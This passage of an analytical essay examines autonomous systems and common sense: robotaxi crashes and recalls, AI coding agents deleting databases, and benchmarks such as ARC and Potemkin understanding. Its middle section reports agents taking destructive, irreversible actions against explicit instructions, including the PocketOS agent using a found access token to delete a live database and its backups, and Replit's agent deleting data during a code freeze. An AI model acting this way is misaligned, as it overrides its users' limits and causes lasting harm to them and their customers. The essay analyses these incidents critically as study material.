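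People at Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. One remote operator saw the woman thrown onto the taxi's hood and heard the bumps, yet Cruise's first internal alert described a minor collision. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, although a bystander did. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the taxi had dragged her, but Cruise did not point this out in its first meetings with state and federal regulators. It relied on a video, which the regulators may not have seen properly because of poor internet connections. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead them. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise said it had updated the software and recalled its vehicles, and that its chief executive and other leaders had left.

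### AI agents that deleted data

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. The agent ran on a language model. Such models are trained on a lot of text about databases, backups and the people who depend on them, so the agent might have been expected to have more relevant background information than Uber's software had about pedestrians.

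The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Gizmochina reports that the agent was working in a test environment, a separate copy where mistakes should do no harm, when it ran into a problem with account credentials. Without asking Crane what to do, it searched the company's code, found an access token in a separate file and used it to send a command that deleted the storage volume behind the live database. The deletion, which included the backups, took nine seconds.

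An AI agent deleted a company's entire database despite instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026). The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that disrupted the company and its customers. The loss does not seem to have been permanent. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Railway, which hosted the data, helped restore it, though a full reconstruction was expected to take weeks.

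Searching for a working key is a sensible way to get past a login problem if nothing else matters. A new employee locked out of a test system might look for a key too, but would probably ask before using one from an unrelated file to delete something. The agent may not have registered that the volume held the live data, or it may have known this and given too little weight to the instruction. It is unclear from the reports which happened, because they rely largely on Crane's public posts, and there seems to have been no independent investigation like the one in Tempe.

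The agent's own explanation doesn't settle what caused the deletion either. A news report preserved in the AI Incident Database's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes it as writing "I violated every principle I was given". A language model writes such a confession after the event, the same way it writes any other text, so the confession can match the facts without revealing the cause. Readers can also easily take it as evidence that the agent knew better and felt sorry, and the report's headline describes the agent as "cheerfully" admitting its fault.

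Much of the damage depended on people's decisions. Someone had left a token where the agent could find it, the token could delete live data, and one command could destroy the database and its backups together. Crane himself blamed "systemic failures". A careless human programmer with the same access could have done the same harm.

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had documented his experiment with the agent online. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

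*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes two later cases. In September 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its user had told it to change only a test copy. A Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another had blurred the boundary between the copy and the original, which a person could easily have missed too. In November, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude recovered the files because Dropbox, a storage service, had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them, whereas PocketOS lost its backups along with its database.

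The Tom's Hardware article *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* calls Claude a "humbled agent" and quotes its apology to Baude, in which Claude blamed its "own carelessness". An apology like this can restore a user's trust without making another deletion less likely.

### Which failures involved projection?

These cases are known because something went wrong or nearly did, so we can't tell from them how often such systems fail or whether people would have done better. A fair comparison would also count the uneventful trips and finished tasks, as researchers try to do in studies of robotaxi safety. The woman in San Francisco was the first pedestrian injured in an accident involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles of driving.

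The cases are also poor evidence of what people believed. To show projection, an investigator would need to know why someone trusted the machine with control. The NTSB could establish from video and phone records that the operator in Tempe was not watching the road, but not what she thought the car understood. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. She may have come to rely too much on the car because those trips went well, or she may just have been bored.

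Uber expected its software to make mistakes and put an operator in the car to catch them, but it failed to make sure that the operator was watching. The crash is therefore better evidence of a missing ability in the software and poor safety management than of Uber projecting a human understanding of pedestrians onto the software.

The pneumonia researchers avoided projection by not assuming that a neural network with a high score had the medical knowledge of a doctor with the same record. The danger would have been a hospital using the network and a doctor reading "low risk" as a colleague's judgment that the patient could safely go home.

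Cruise is harder to classify. Its confidence had some basis in the millions of miles its own cars had driven, but the company could learn little from that record about what a car would do with a person trapped underneath it. Koopman criticizes a common industry argument that superior sensors and very fast reactions will make robotaxis safer than human drivers. That argument resembles the Ability Model that Dreyfuss and Raux describe, in which success at something hard for people implies success at something easier. A human driver with superhuman eyesight and reflexes would know that a person who had just disappeared under the car was still there. But the reports don't prove that Cruise's engineers reasoned this way, and a bad rule for pulling over is enough to explain the dragging.

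The best evidence of projection comes from the AI agents, though it is still indirect. Crane's and Lemkin's agents both had instructions in ordinary language that should have prevented the deletions, but they also had enough access to make the deletions anyway. Giving an employee both the rule and the access usually works, because the employee understands why the rule exists and would stop to ask before doing something that might break it. Relying on the same rule to restrain an agent makes sense only if the agent will apply it much as an employee would. But Crane may not have known that the agent could reach a token with such broad permissions, in which case he had misjudged its access as well as its understanding.

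## Should an AI that controls outcomes share human common sense?

The instructions that failed to protect PocketOS's database relied on common sense that the agent may have lacked. Several researchers have argued that a machine needs common sense before anyone lets it act alone, and Mitchell's warning about autonomy rests on the same thought. The argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who controls outcomes in the everyday world will meet situations that nobody listed in advance.
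2. Instructions leave most of what matters unsaid.
3. People fill these gaps with common sense.
4. When a machine acts alone, no person is there to fill the gaps for it.
5. A machine that acts alone therefore needs common sense of its own.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. A man who asks his neighbor to water the plants while he is away does not add that she should stop if water drips into the flat below or call someone if she smells gas, and he could never list every such exception. Step 5 is less secure because it follows only if nothing but common sense can fill the gaps in instructions. It also leaves open how human the machine's common sense has to be. A machine could turn off the tap for reasons no neighbor would recognize and still prevent damage to the flat below.

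### The car at the red light

The computer scientists Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque argue in their book *Machines Like Us* (2022) that an AI that controls outcomes should have common sense. In TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, Brachman says that nobody should release a supposedly autonomous system that lacks it. Levesque adds that it is impossible to anticipate everything that will happen and write it down in a manual. They use "common sense" to mean both everyday knowledge and the ability to reason with it to reach practical goals.

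In a review of *Machines Like Us*, the AI researcher Henry Kautz (2023) explains the book's proposal using one of its examples. A machine is driving to a store and stops at a red light, which is still red five minutes later. Following the rule to wait for green would keep the car there indefinitely. To do better, the machine has to work out why the light hasn't changed. If the light is broken, it can make a U-turn, go down a block and cross at the next intersection. But if it hears a marching band and the date is July 4, the city has probably closed the street for a parade, and the next intersection may be blocked as well. It should then look for a route that avoids the parade or, if there is none, go to a similar store, which it can choose only if it knows what the trip was for.

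Brachman and Levesque also sketch how to build such a machine. It would use symbols to represent things and the relations between them. The most basic layer would contain facts that people never bother to state, such as that some things are physical (owls, lakes) and others are not (numbers, beliefs), and that things have properties, which events change over time. A higher layer would contain everyday concepts with typical features that can have exceptions. For example, a birthday party usually takes place on or near the birthday, but someone might have theirs a month later. One set of procedures would interpret observations ("there is a parade"), and another would turn a goal into a plan ("take the bridge"). Brachman calls the book a good start and says that a working system would need much more.

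In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI* and a related New York Times essay, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis described two options. People could keep the AI of the time and greatly restrict what it was allowed to do, or develop machines that understood the world well enough to be safe with more freedom. Marcus and Davis thought such machines would have to start from concepts of time, space and causality. They had asked Google whether George Washington owned a computer, which anyone can answer by knowing that he died before computers were invented. None of the first ten results got it right. A current language model answers this easily, but the choice between the two options does not depend on the example. Their position is less demanding than Brachman's rule because it allows machines without common sense as long as people restrict them.

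In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished "reckoning", the calculation that computers do extremely well, from "judgment", which he described as careful thought that rests on ethical commitment and responds to the situation as it really is. A reckoning system can process its data without error, but it has no stake in whether the data match the world. Smith worried that people would use reckoning systems for work that requires judgment, and that they would be so impressed by these systems that they would begin to expect only reckoning from one another.

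*Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a 2021 essay by William Hasselberger in The New Atlantis, gives a reason to connect common sense with having a stake in things. Hasselberger knows countless facts about his coffee mug, including that it would break if he dropped it from the window and that it weighs less than Saturn. But when a gust of wind ruffles his papers, the only fact that matters is that the mug can hold them down. He takes common sense to be mainly this ability to see what matters, and he quotes the philosopher John Haugeland as saying that "computers don't give a damn".

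If Smith is right, Brachman and Levesque's design would not be enough, because a machine could know everything about parades and still care about nothing. But Smith's requirement is harder to test, because it is unclear what would show that a car cared about arriving. A regulator deciding whether to license the car could only use the test an engineer can run, which is whether the car finds its way around a parade.

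### Must someone write common sense down?

Brachman and Levesque think a machine with common sense must represent its knowledge explicitly, in symbols, and they say nobody has yet found an alternative. As evidence, they point out that people can say what they know, work out what would have happened if things had been different, and learn about the world by reading, all of which makes sense if human thought uses something like symbols. Most researchers in this tradition expected programmers to enter the basic knowledge by hand. Others expected a machine to learn it from data, as neural networks do.

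Kautz praises the book for attempting a general account of the physical, mental and social world, which he says almost nobody working on neural networks had tried. But he doubts that the proposed reasoning would work, because any observation has an unlimited number of possible explanations. The light might be broken, the street might be closed, or a sensor in the road might have missed the car. A machine that reasons from typical cases and exceptions would need a rule for choosing between competing explanations in every possible circumstance. The number of rules would be astronomical, so Kautz would use probabilities instead.

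As an example with invented numbers, suppose a fault causes 95 of every 100 five-minute waits at the red light and a parade causes the other 5. Drivers hear a marching band in 90 percent of the parade cases and in 1 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 long waits, 45 would involve a parade and a band, and 9 or 10 would involve a fault and a band. A driver who hears a band should therefore be about 83 percent sure there is a parade, and even surer on July 4. The machine needs only estimates of how often things happen, which it can learn from data, so nobody has to write a rule about bands and traffic lights.

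A machine can store such probabilities in a form that people can read, so learning common sense does not have to make it a black box. This matters because Brachman and Levesque want a machine to have reasons for what it does, not only to behave correctly. Levesque says that a system has to be guided by the right principles, not just recite them when asked. He also complains that people understand very little about how language models reach their answers, and the pneumonia researchers rejected their neural networks out of a similar concern.

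The five steps are the same whether programmers write common sense down or a machine learns it, but the way to check that the machine has it differs. An inspector can search written knowledge for the fact that deep water stops cars, but mostly has to test a neural network on flooded roads and hope that the tests resemble the roads it will encounter.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Step 1 is about the everyday world, but people can also use a machine in a much more limited setting. A chess program only has to handle pieces that were defined in advance. Robotaxis are a harder case. The company that runs them chooses the streets, maps them in advance and can keep the cars parked in bad weather, but it cannot control who walks into the road.

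The largest public record comes from Waymo, whose cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

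Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate over the same miles. They had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93. The human rates come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas and leave out freeways. Waymo weights these rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people fail to report about a third of them, but does not correct the other two rows for this. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

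Waymo has an interest in the result, so outside research is useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, summarizes its study in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In the full study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent.

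Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 percent. The cars also ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often. The results differed by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. Waymo's own figures show a much larger reduction in San Francisco, with 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The two comparisons cover different years and kinds of crash, but the choice of human drivers may also matter. Teoh and colleagues used drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo adjusted for the places where its cars drive.

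Critics object most strongly to claims about deaths. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman says the cars need to drive about a billion miles before anyone can compare death rates. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for this. In the insurance institute's data, human drivers were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. At that rate, they would be involved in only about six over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. Koopman also points out that most of Waymo's miles come from places with good driving conditions, without snowstorms or hurricanes.

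The average human driver is a low standard too, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below this average does not make a car "safe". Also, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by about as much as injuries, and that this measure doesn't depend on whether its car has passengers.

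A report by Impact NYC compared Waymo's cars with New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. It found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes but a higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller (2026), in the newsletter Changing Lanes, calls the finding wrong. Professional drivers are a reasonable group to compare with robotaxis, but Waymo counts only about three serious crashes involving its cars, so one or two more would change the rate a great deal.

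Even after these deductions, the record counts against Brachman's rule as he states it. By Waymo's figures, average drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes over the same miles. Human drivers have common sense, but they also get tired and distracted, and on an ordinary street, paying attention probably prevents more crashes than understanding unusual events such as parades. Waymo also argues that its cars constantly meet difficult situations, and that its crash rate could not be so low if they handled them badly. This is a fair reply to the claim that every gap in a machine's knowledge will lead to injury.

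### When the setting changes

Crash rates are less informative about situations that are rare, or in which a mistake happens to hurt nobody. Anyone who has ridden a school bus knows that it stops with flashing red lights so that children can cross the road, and that a car waiting behind it is not in its way. Waymo's software had a feature to avoid holding up buses. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they might be blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

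Waymo corrected the software in November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a year later the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began to examine whether the correction had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after the correction. This shows that the problem continued, but it doesn't alone prove that the correction failed, since the period after it was several times longer than the period before.

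The original fault affected all 3,067 cars that ran the software. A person who misunderstands school buses endangers the children on one route, while a fleet can make the same mistake in several cities on the same morning. The average crash rate does not reflect this difference.

Another recall followed an incident in April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. While Waymo worked on a permanent solution, it stopped its cars from driving at times and places where such floods were likely. Restriction of this kind was one of the two options that Marcus and Davis offered.

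Restriction protects people only while the company stays inside the limits it has tested, and companies want to expand. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, three Waymo cars had driven into closed construction zones, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from driving in closed lanes. Its safety figures do not cover freeways, so its good record on city streets was no evidence of how the cars would behave on freeways.

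The broken red light became a real problem in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person at the company to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that some had to wait for a reply, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service and has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

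Brachman and Levesque's imaginary car works out the problem by itself, while Waymo's cars rely on a person's common sense. Relying on a person works well when one traffic light fails but badly when a thousand fail at once. Other people at Waymo watch the weather and decide which roads to close to the cars. The low crash rates are therefore evidence about cars supported by a good deal of human judgment, and don't show how the cars would do without it.

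### Whose common sense?

Step 3 assumes that people would fill the gaps in much the same way. In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts measured how much common sense people share. They collected judgments from 2,046 people on 4,407 varied claims. Participants said whether they agreed with a claim and whether they thought most other people would. A claim scored high if people agreed about it and knew that they agreed.

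Plainly worded, factual claims about the everyday physical world scored highest. People who were better at reading others' feelings tended to have more common sense by this measure, while age and gender made no clear difference. But Whiting and Watts found that a large group as a whole shared very little common sense. They measured this as the fraction of claims, q, on which a fraction of the people, p, all agreed.

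Most people can accept each claim in a set even if there is no claim that everyone accepts. For example, if ten people judge ten claims and each person rejects a different one, every claim has 90 percent support. Yet any two people accept only eight of the same claims, any five accept only five, and all ten accept none. In the real data, at most a small fraction of people agreed on more than a small fraction of the claims.

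The result depends partly on which claims the researchers chose, since a list with more statements about falling objects would have produced more agreement. Even so, the result makes "human common sense" a poor specification for an engineer. Few claims are obvious to everyone, so a machine limited to those would have little to work with, and if it learned one group's assumptions instead, other people would find some of its decisions strange.

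This objection is less serious than it looks for many kinds of control. The failures in Tempe and San Francisco involved the kind of facts people agree on most, such as that someone walking across a road will probably keep walking. People also don't have to agree on a single answer. Two drivers might choose different routes around a parade, and either route would do as long as it avoided the marchers.

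The objection is much stronger when the gap concerns priorities. Drivers disagree about how long to wait behind a delivery van and how much inconvenience to accept for a little extra safety, and knowing more about vans would not settle the disagreement. Brachman concedes that common sense "only takes you so far". TechTarget notes that subway stations need signs telling people not to climb down after something they have dropped on the tracks, so common sense also fails in people who have it. The argument therefore supports giving machines a basic knowledge of how the world works, but it does not support letting machines with that knowledge decide matters on which sensible people disagree.

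### Limits instead of understanding

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute step 4, which treats a machine as either alone or under someone's constant direction. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, that people can keep under control by ordinary means. They have little faith in leaving safety to the AI's own decisions, but they also doubt that a person should approve every action. That would slow everything down, so the person would either start approving without looking or lose business to a less careful competitor.

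Most of their methods lie between these extremes and come from older kinds of engineering. Auditors can test a system before and during use. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unusually. A fail-safe puts a machine into a safe state when something breaks, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible. In a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic tools handle some responses that must be faster than any human, while people remain in charge of the plant.

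Limiting what a machine can do has a great advantage over relying on common sense, because the limit works even in situations that nobody foresaw. Backups are safe from an agent that has no permission to delete them, whatever problem it runs into and however it reasons about that problem. A token with narrower permissions would have protected PocketOS this way.

Limits work less well when no option is harmless. An agent that stops halfway through tidying a database usually wastes some of its owner's time. A car that stops may block an ambulance, and the Cruise taxi did harm by pulling over, which its designers considered the safer choice. A fail-safe depends on its designer's guess about which state will be safe, and that guess can be wrong in a strange enough situation. Limits can also make a machine useless. A company could stop an agent from sending harmful emails by blocking it from sending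 any, but then it could not answer customers.

Asking a person for help works only if the machine recognizes that something is unusual. Waymo's cars did so at the dark traffic lights. The car at the flooded road detected the water and slowed down, but did not treat it as a reason to stop. A separate monitoring system can catch some of these cases, but it also needs some idea of what is normal. Knowing when to ask is part of common sense, and a machine that acts quickly needs at least that part of it.

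Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, which makes it harder for people to monitor and control. They expect regulation and the consequences of mistakes to restrain this. Their example is the robotaxi business, where the cautious Waymo did well while Uber and Cruise took more risks and dropped out. This gives their view some support, but it involves very few companies, and the market and regulators punished Uber and Cruise only after their cars had killed or injured someone. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, and they assume that AI will not become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. If it did, the people who set the limits might not foresee how a system could get around them.

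### Which kinds of control need common sense?

Whether a machine needs common sense depends more on what people let it do than on how intelligent it is. The most important factors are whether people can describe in advance nearly everything the machine will encounter and, if they can't, whether it can do something harmless while it waits for help.

| What the machine controls | Can people list the situations? | Can it safely stop and wait? | Does it need its own common sense? |
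|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in a chess game | Yes | Yes | No |
| A copy of a database, with backups elsewhere | No | Yes | Helpful, but limits can do the job |
| A taxi on mapped streets, with remote staff | Mostly | Usually | Some, especially to know when to ask |
| A live database and its only backups | No | Yes, if it knows that it should | Yes, unless someone removes the access |
| A car on any road in any weather, with no remote staff | No | Not always | Yes |

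The second and fourth rows could describe the same software. In the fourth, the owner can either find an agent with better judgment or spend an afternoon restricting this one's permissions, and for now the permissions are easier to verify. Restricting permissions is not an alternative for the car in the last row. It will meet floods, parades and injured people where no one can help in time and stopping may do harm, so the argument for common sense fully applies to it.

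How much human common sense an AI needs can change with its use, even if the software stays the same. When Waymo expanded from city streets to freeways, the cars' record on city streets didn't describe their freeway driving. A hospital may need little common sense from a model whose risk scores prompt a doctor's review, but it needs much more once doctors stop reviewing.

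## Do today's AI systems understand the world as people do?

People who give an AI system a task that requires common sense need to know whether it has any. Current language models answer most everyday questions correctly, but there is often more than one way to reach a correct answer, and a method that works on one question may fail on the next. More than a century ago, psychologists found that Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to his questioners' unconscious movements and usually failed when they didn't know the answer themselves.

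### Clever Hans

In 1904 a German horse called Clever Hans became famous as the first thinking animal. Hans tapped a hoof to solve sums, tell the time, identify playing cards and name the composers of pieces of music. Observers suspected that his trainer was giving him the answers, but Hans could perform when the trainer was absent, and an official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine. Melanie Mitchell retold the story in a December 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and wrote up the talk as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

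The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907 by changing the conditions. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been watching for slight changes in the questioner's expression and using them to decide when to stop tapping. The questioners didn't know they were making these changes, and Hans could read Pfungst's face even when Pfungst tried to keep it still.

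Hans would have given the same answers whether he was adding or reading the questioner's face, as long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. Asking him a thousand more sums in the same way would not have shown which he was doing. The pneumonia researchers faced the same problem, since their test patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data.

### Testing machines like babies and animals

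Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow their methods from people who study babies and animals, because those researchers can't assume that their subjects think as adults do. She proposes six principles:

1. Watch for your own anthropomorphism. The expression that means happiness in a baby means terror in a monkey.
2. Doubt your favorite explanation, and design control experiments that could prove it wrong, as Pfungst did.
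3. Vary the questions in ways that would not trouble anyone who had the ability.
4. Find out how the system reached its answer.
5. Distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is the ability the test is supposed to measure.
6. Study the errors, and publish results that disappoint.

Mitchell's example of the second principle is a long dispute about infants. In 2007 researchers reported that babies who watched a puppet show reached for a puppet that had helped another up a hill, rather than one that had pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced when it reached the top, and found that babies preferred whichever puppet appeared when the climber bounced. The first group answered with new experiments in 2015. In 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Mitchell says that such exchanges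 are rare in AI, where researchers usually report a benchmark score and move on.

The fifth principle applies both when a test-taker scores high without having an ability and when one scores low despite having it. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that young babies don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think the babies do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements.

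### Right answers from the wrong rule

Mitchell and her colleagues applied these ideas to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only basic ideas that people acquire early, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's model o3 solved 88 percent of a set of 100 ARC puzzles.

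In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked whether models solve such puzzles with the ideas Chollet had in mind. They gave o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 480 easier puzzles called ConceptARC, which is built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They asked each model for the rule as well as the finished grid. For comparison, they used the answers of people who had done the same puzzles in an earlier study. The team then read each rule and judged whether it captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong.

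In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row, and a person described the rule that way. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest. Claude could sort the colors because the models received the grids as text, with a number for each color. The rule fits the examples and gives the correct answer, but the numbers are arbitrary. If someone swapped the codes for red and brown, the rule might well stop working, while a person looking at the colors would notice no change.

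With text input, o3 produced the correct grid for 76 percent of the puzzles, slightly more than people's 73 percent. But for about 27 percent of those correct grids, it stated an unintended or wrong rule. The share was similar for Gemini, about 19 percent for Claude and about 7 percent for people.

About 74 percent of the human rules clearly captured the intended idea. The figure rises to 90 percent only if we leave out the roughly 19 percent that the team could not classify, mostly because they were unclear or missing. People also saw pictures, so they had no numbers to distract them. Nobody has tested whether people would fall for the same shortcuts if they had to work from tables of digits.

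The rule a model states does not prove how it worked either, although the rule matched the grid in more than 90 percent of the cases the researchers checked. When they ran the models three times on a sample of puzzles, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54 to 56 percent of cases, so a model that describes the intended idea in one run may rely on a shortcut in another.

The models did far worse when they received the puzzles as pictures, but here the score made them look less able than they were.

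| Model, with tools for running code | Correct grid from text | Correct grid from pictures | Intended rule from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Gemini described the right idea four times as often as it drew the right grid, partly because the models often misjudged the size of the grid in the picture. A tester who looked only at the grids would have overrated these models on text and underrated them on pictures.

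### Potemkin understanding

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly will assume that the student can recognize one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked why this assumption is safe for people and whether it holds for language models. They argue that it is safe for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong in the same way, so one question can reveal the mistake.

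They put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept labels every possible example or statement x as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone S is a smallest set of questions that catches every human misunderstanding:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers every question on a good exam correctly must understand the concept, because no human misunderstanding would produce all those answers. This inference fails for a machine that interprets the concept in a way no person would. Such a machine can pass the exam and still have the concept wrong, which Mancoridis and colleagues call "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

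The 2025 paper "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 percent of the definitions were right. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40 percent of the time when producing an example that met certain conditions, and just as often when editing one. They also misjudged whether an example was genuine about 28 percent of the time. The paper reports this rate as 55 percent because it doubles the figure so that guessing would score 100. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

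The lack of a human control group weakens the study, because many people can say what a Shakespearean sonnet is but could not write one that scans. The researchers reply that people who understood the concept would not make the kind of mistakes the models made. This is convincing for mistakes in rhyme, but less convincing for failures to spot a psychological bias in a Reddit post.

A second experiment tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so it doesn't require a comparison with people. The researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether what it had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so less than 2 percent of the time. In another version, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers. Claude correctly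 wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. On this test, o3-mini also did poorly, so reasoning did not remove the problem.

### The same tests on newer models

All those models are out of date. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found a large gap between people and GPT-4 on ConceptARC. Within two years, o3 had closed that gap on the text version of the tasks. According to The Decoder, models can now solve nearly all of the original ARC puzzles and a harder second set.

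*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) combined the two approaches. It tested five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 original ARC puzzles. For each puzzle's rule, the models had to write a program that carried it out, judge whether five new pairs of grids obeyed it, invent a pair that did, repair a pair that didn't, and work backward from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

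The models solved 63 to 89 percent of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five further tests on only 21 to 58 percent. On 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen in training, they passed all five tests on 1 to 8 percent. The further tests also changed the ranking, as Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score of the five models but passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

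Some of the drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tests. A solver who passes each of five unrelated tests 85 percent of the time will pass all five only 44 percent of the time. The researchers also ran most models at a low reasoning setting to save money. They kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the ordinary way, but they didn't give people the five tests, and many people who can solve such a puzzle couldn't write a program for it.

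When a model had written a correct program for the rule but still got another test wrong, its wrong answer usually contradicted its own program, so it had the rule but misapplied it. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. It was then given ten new versions of the tests for 20 puzzles on which it had passed everything, and it failed at least one version for 15 of the 20.

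Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, in *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), found the same unevenness with 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. They tested only models that anyone can download, most of them fairly small, so the scores don't show how well the strongest systems would do. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent. It was good at finding the center of things and poor at counting and at telling whether two objects were the same.

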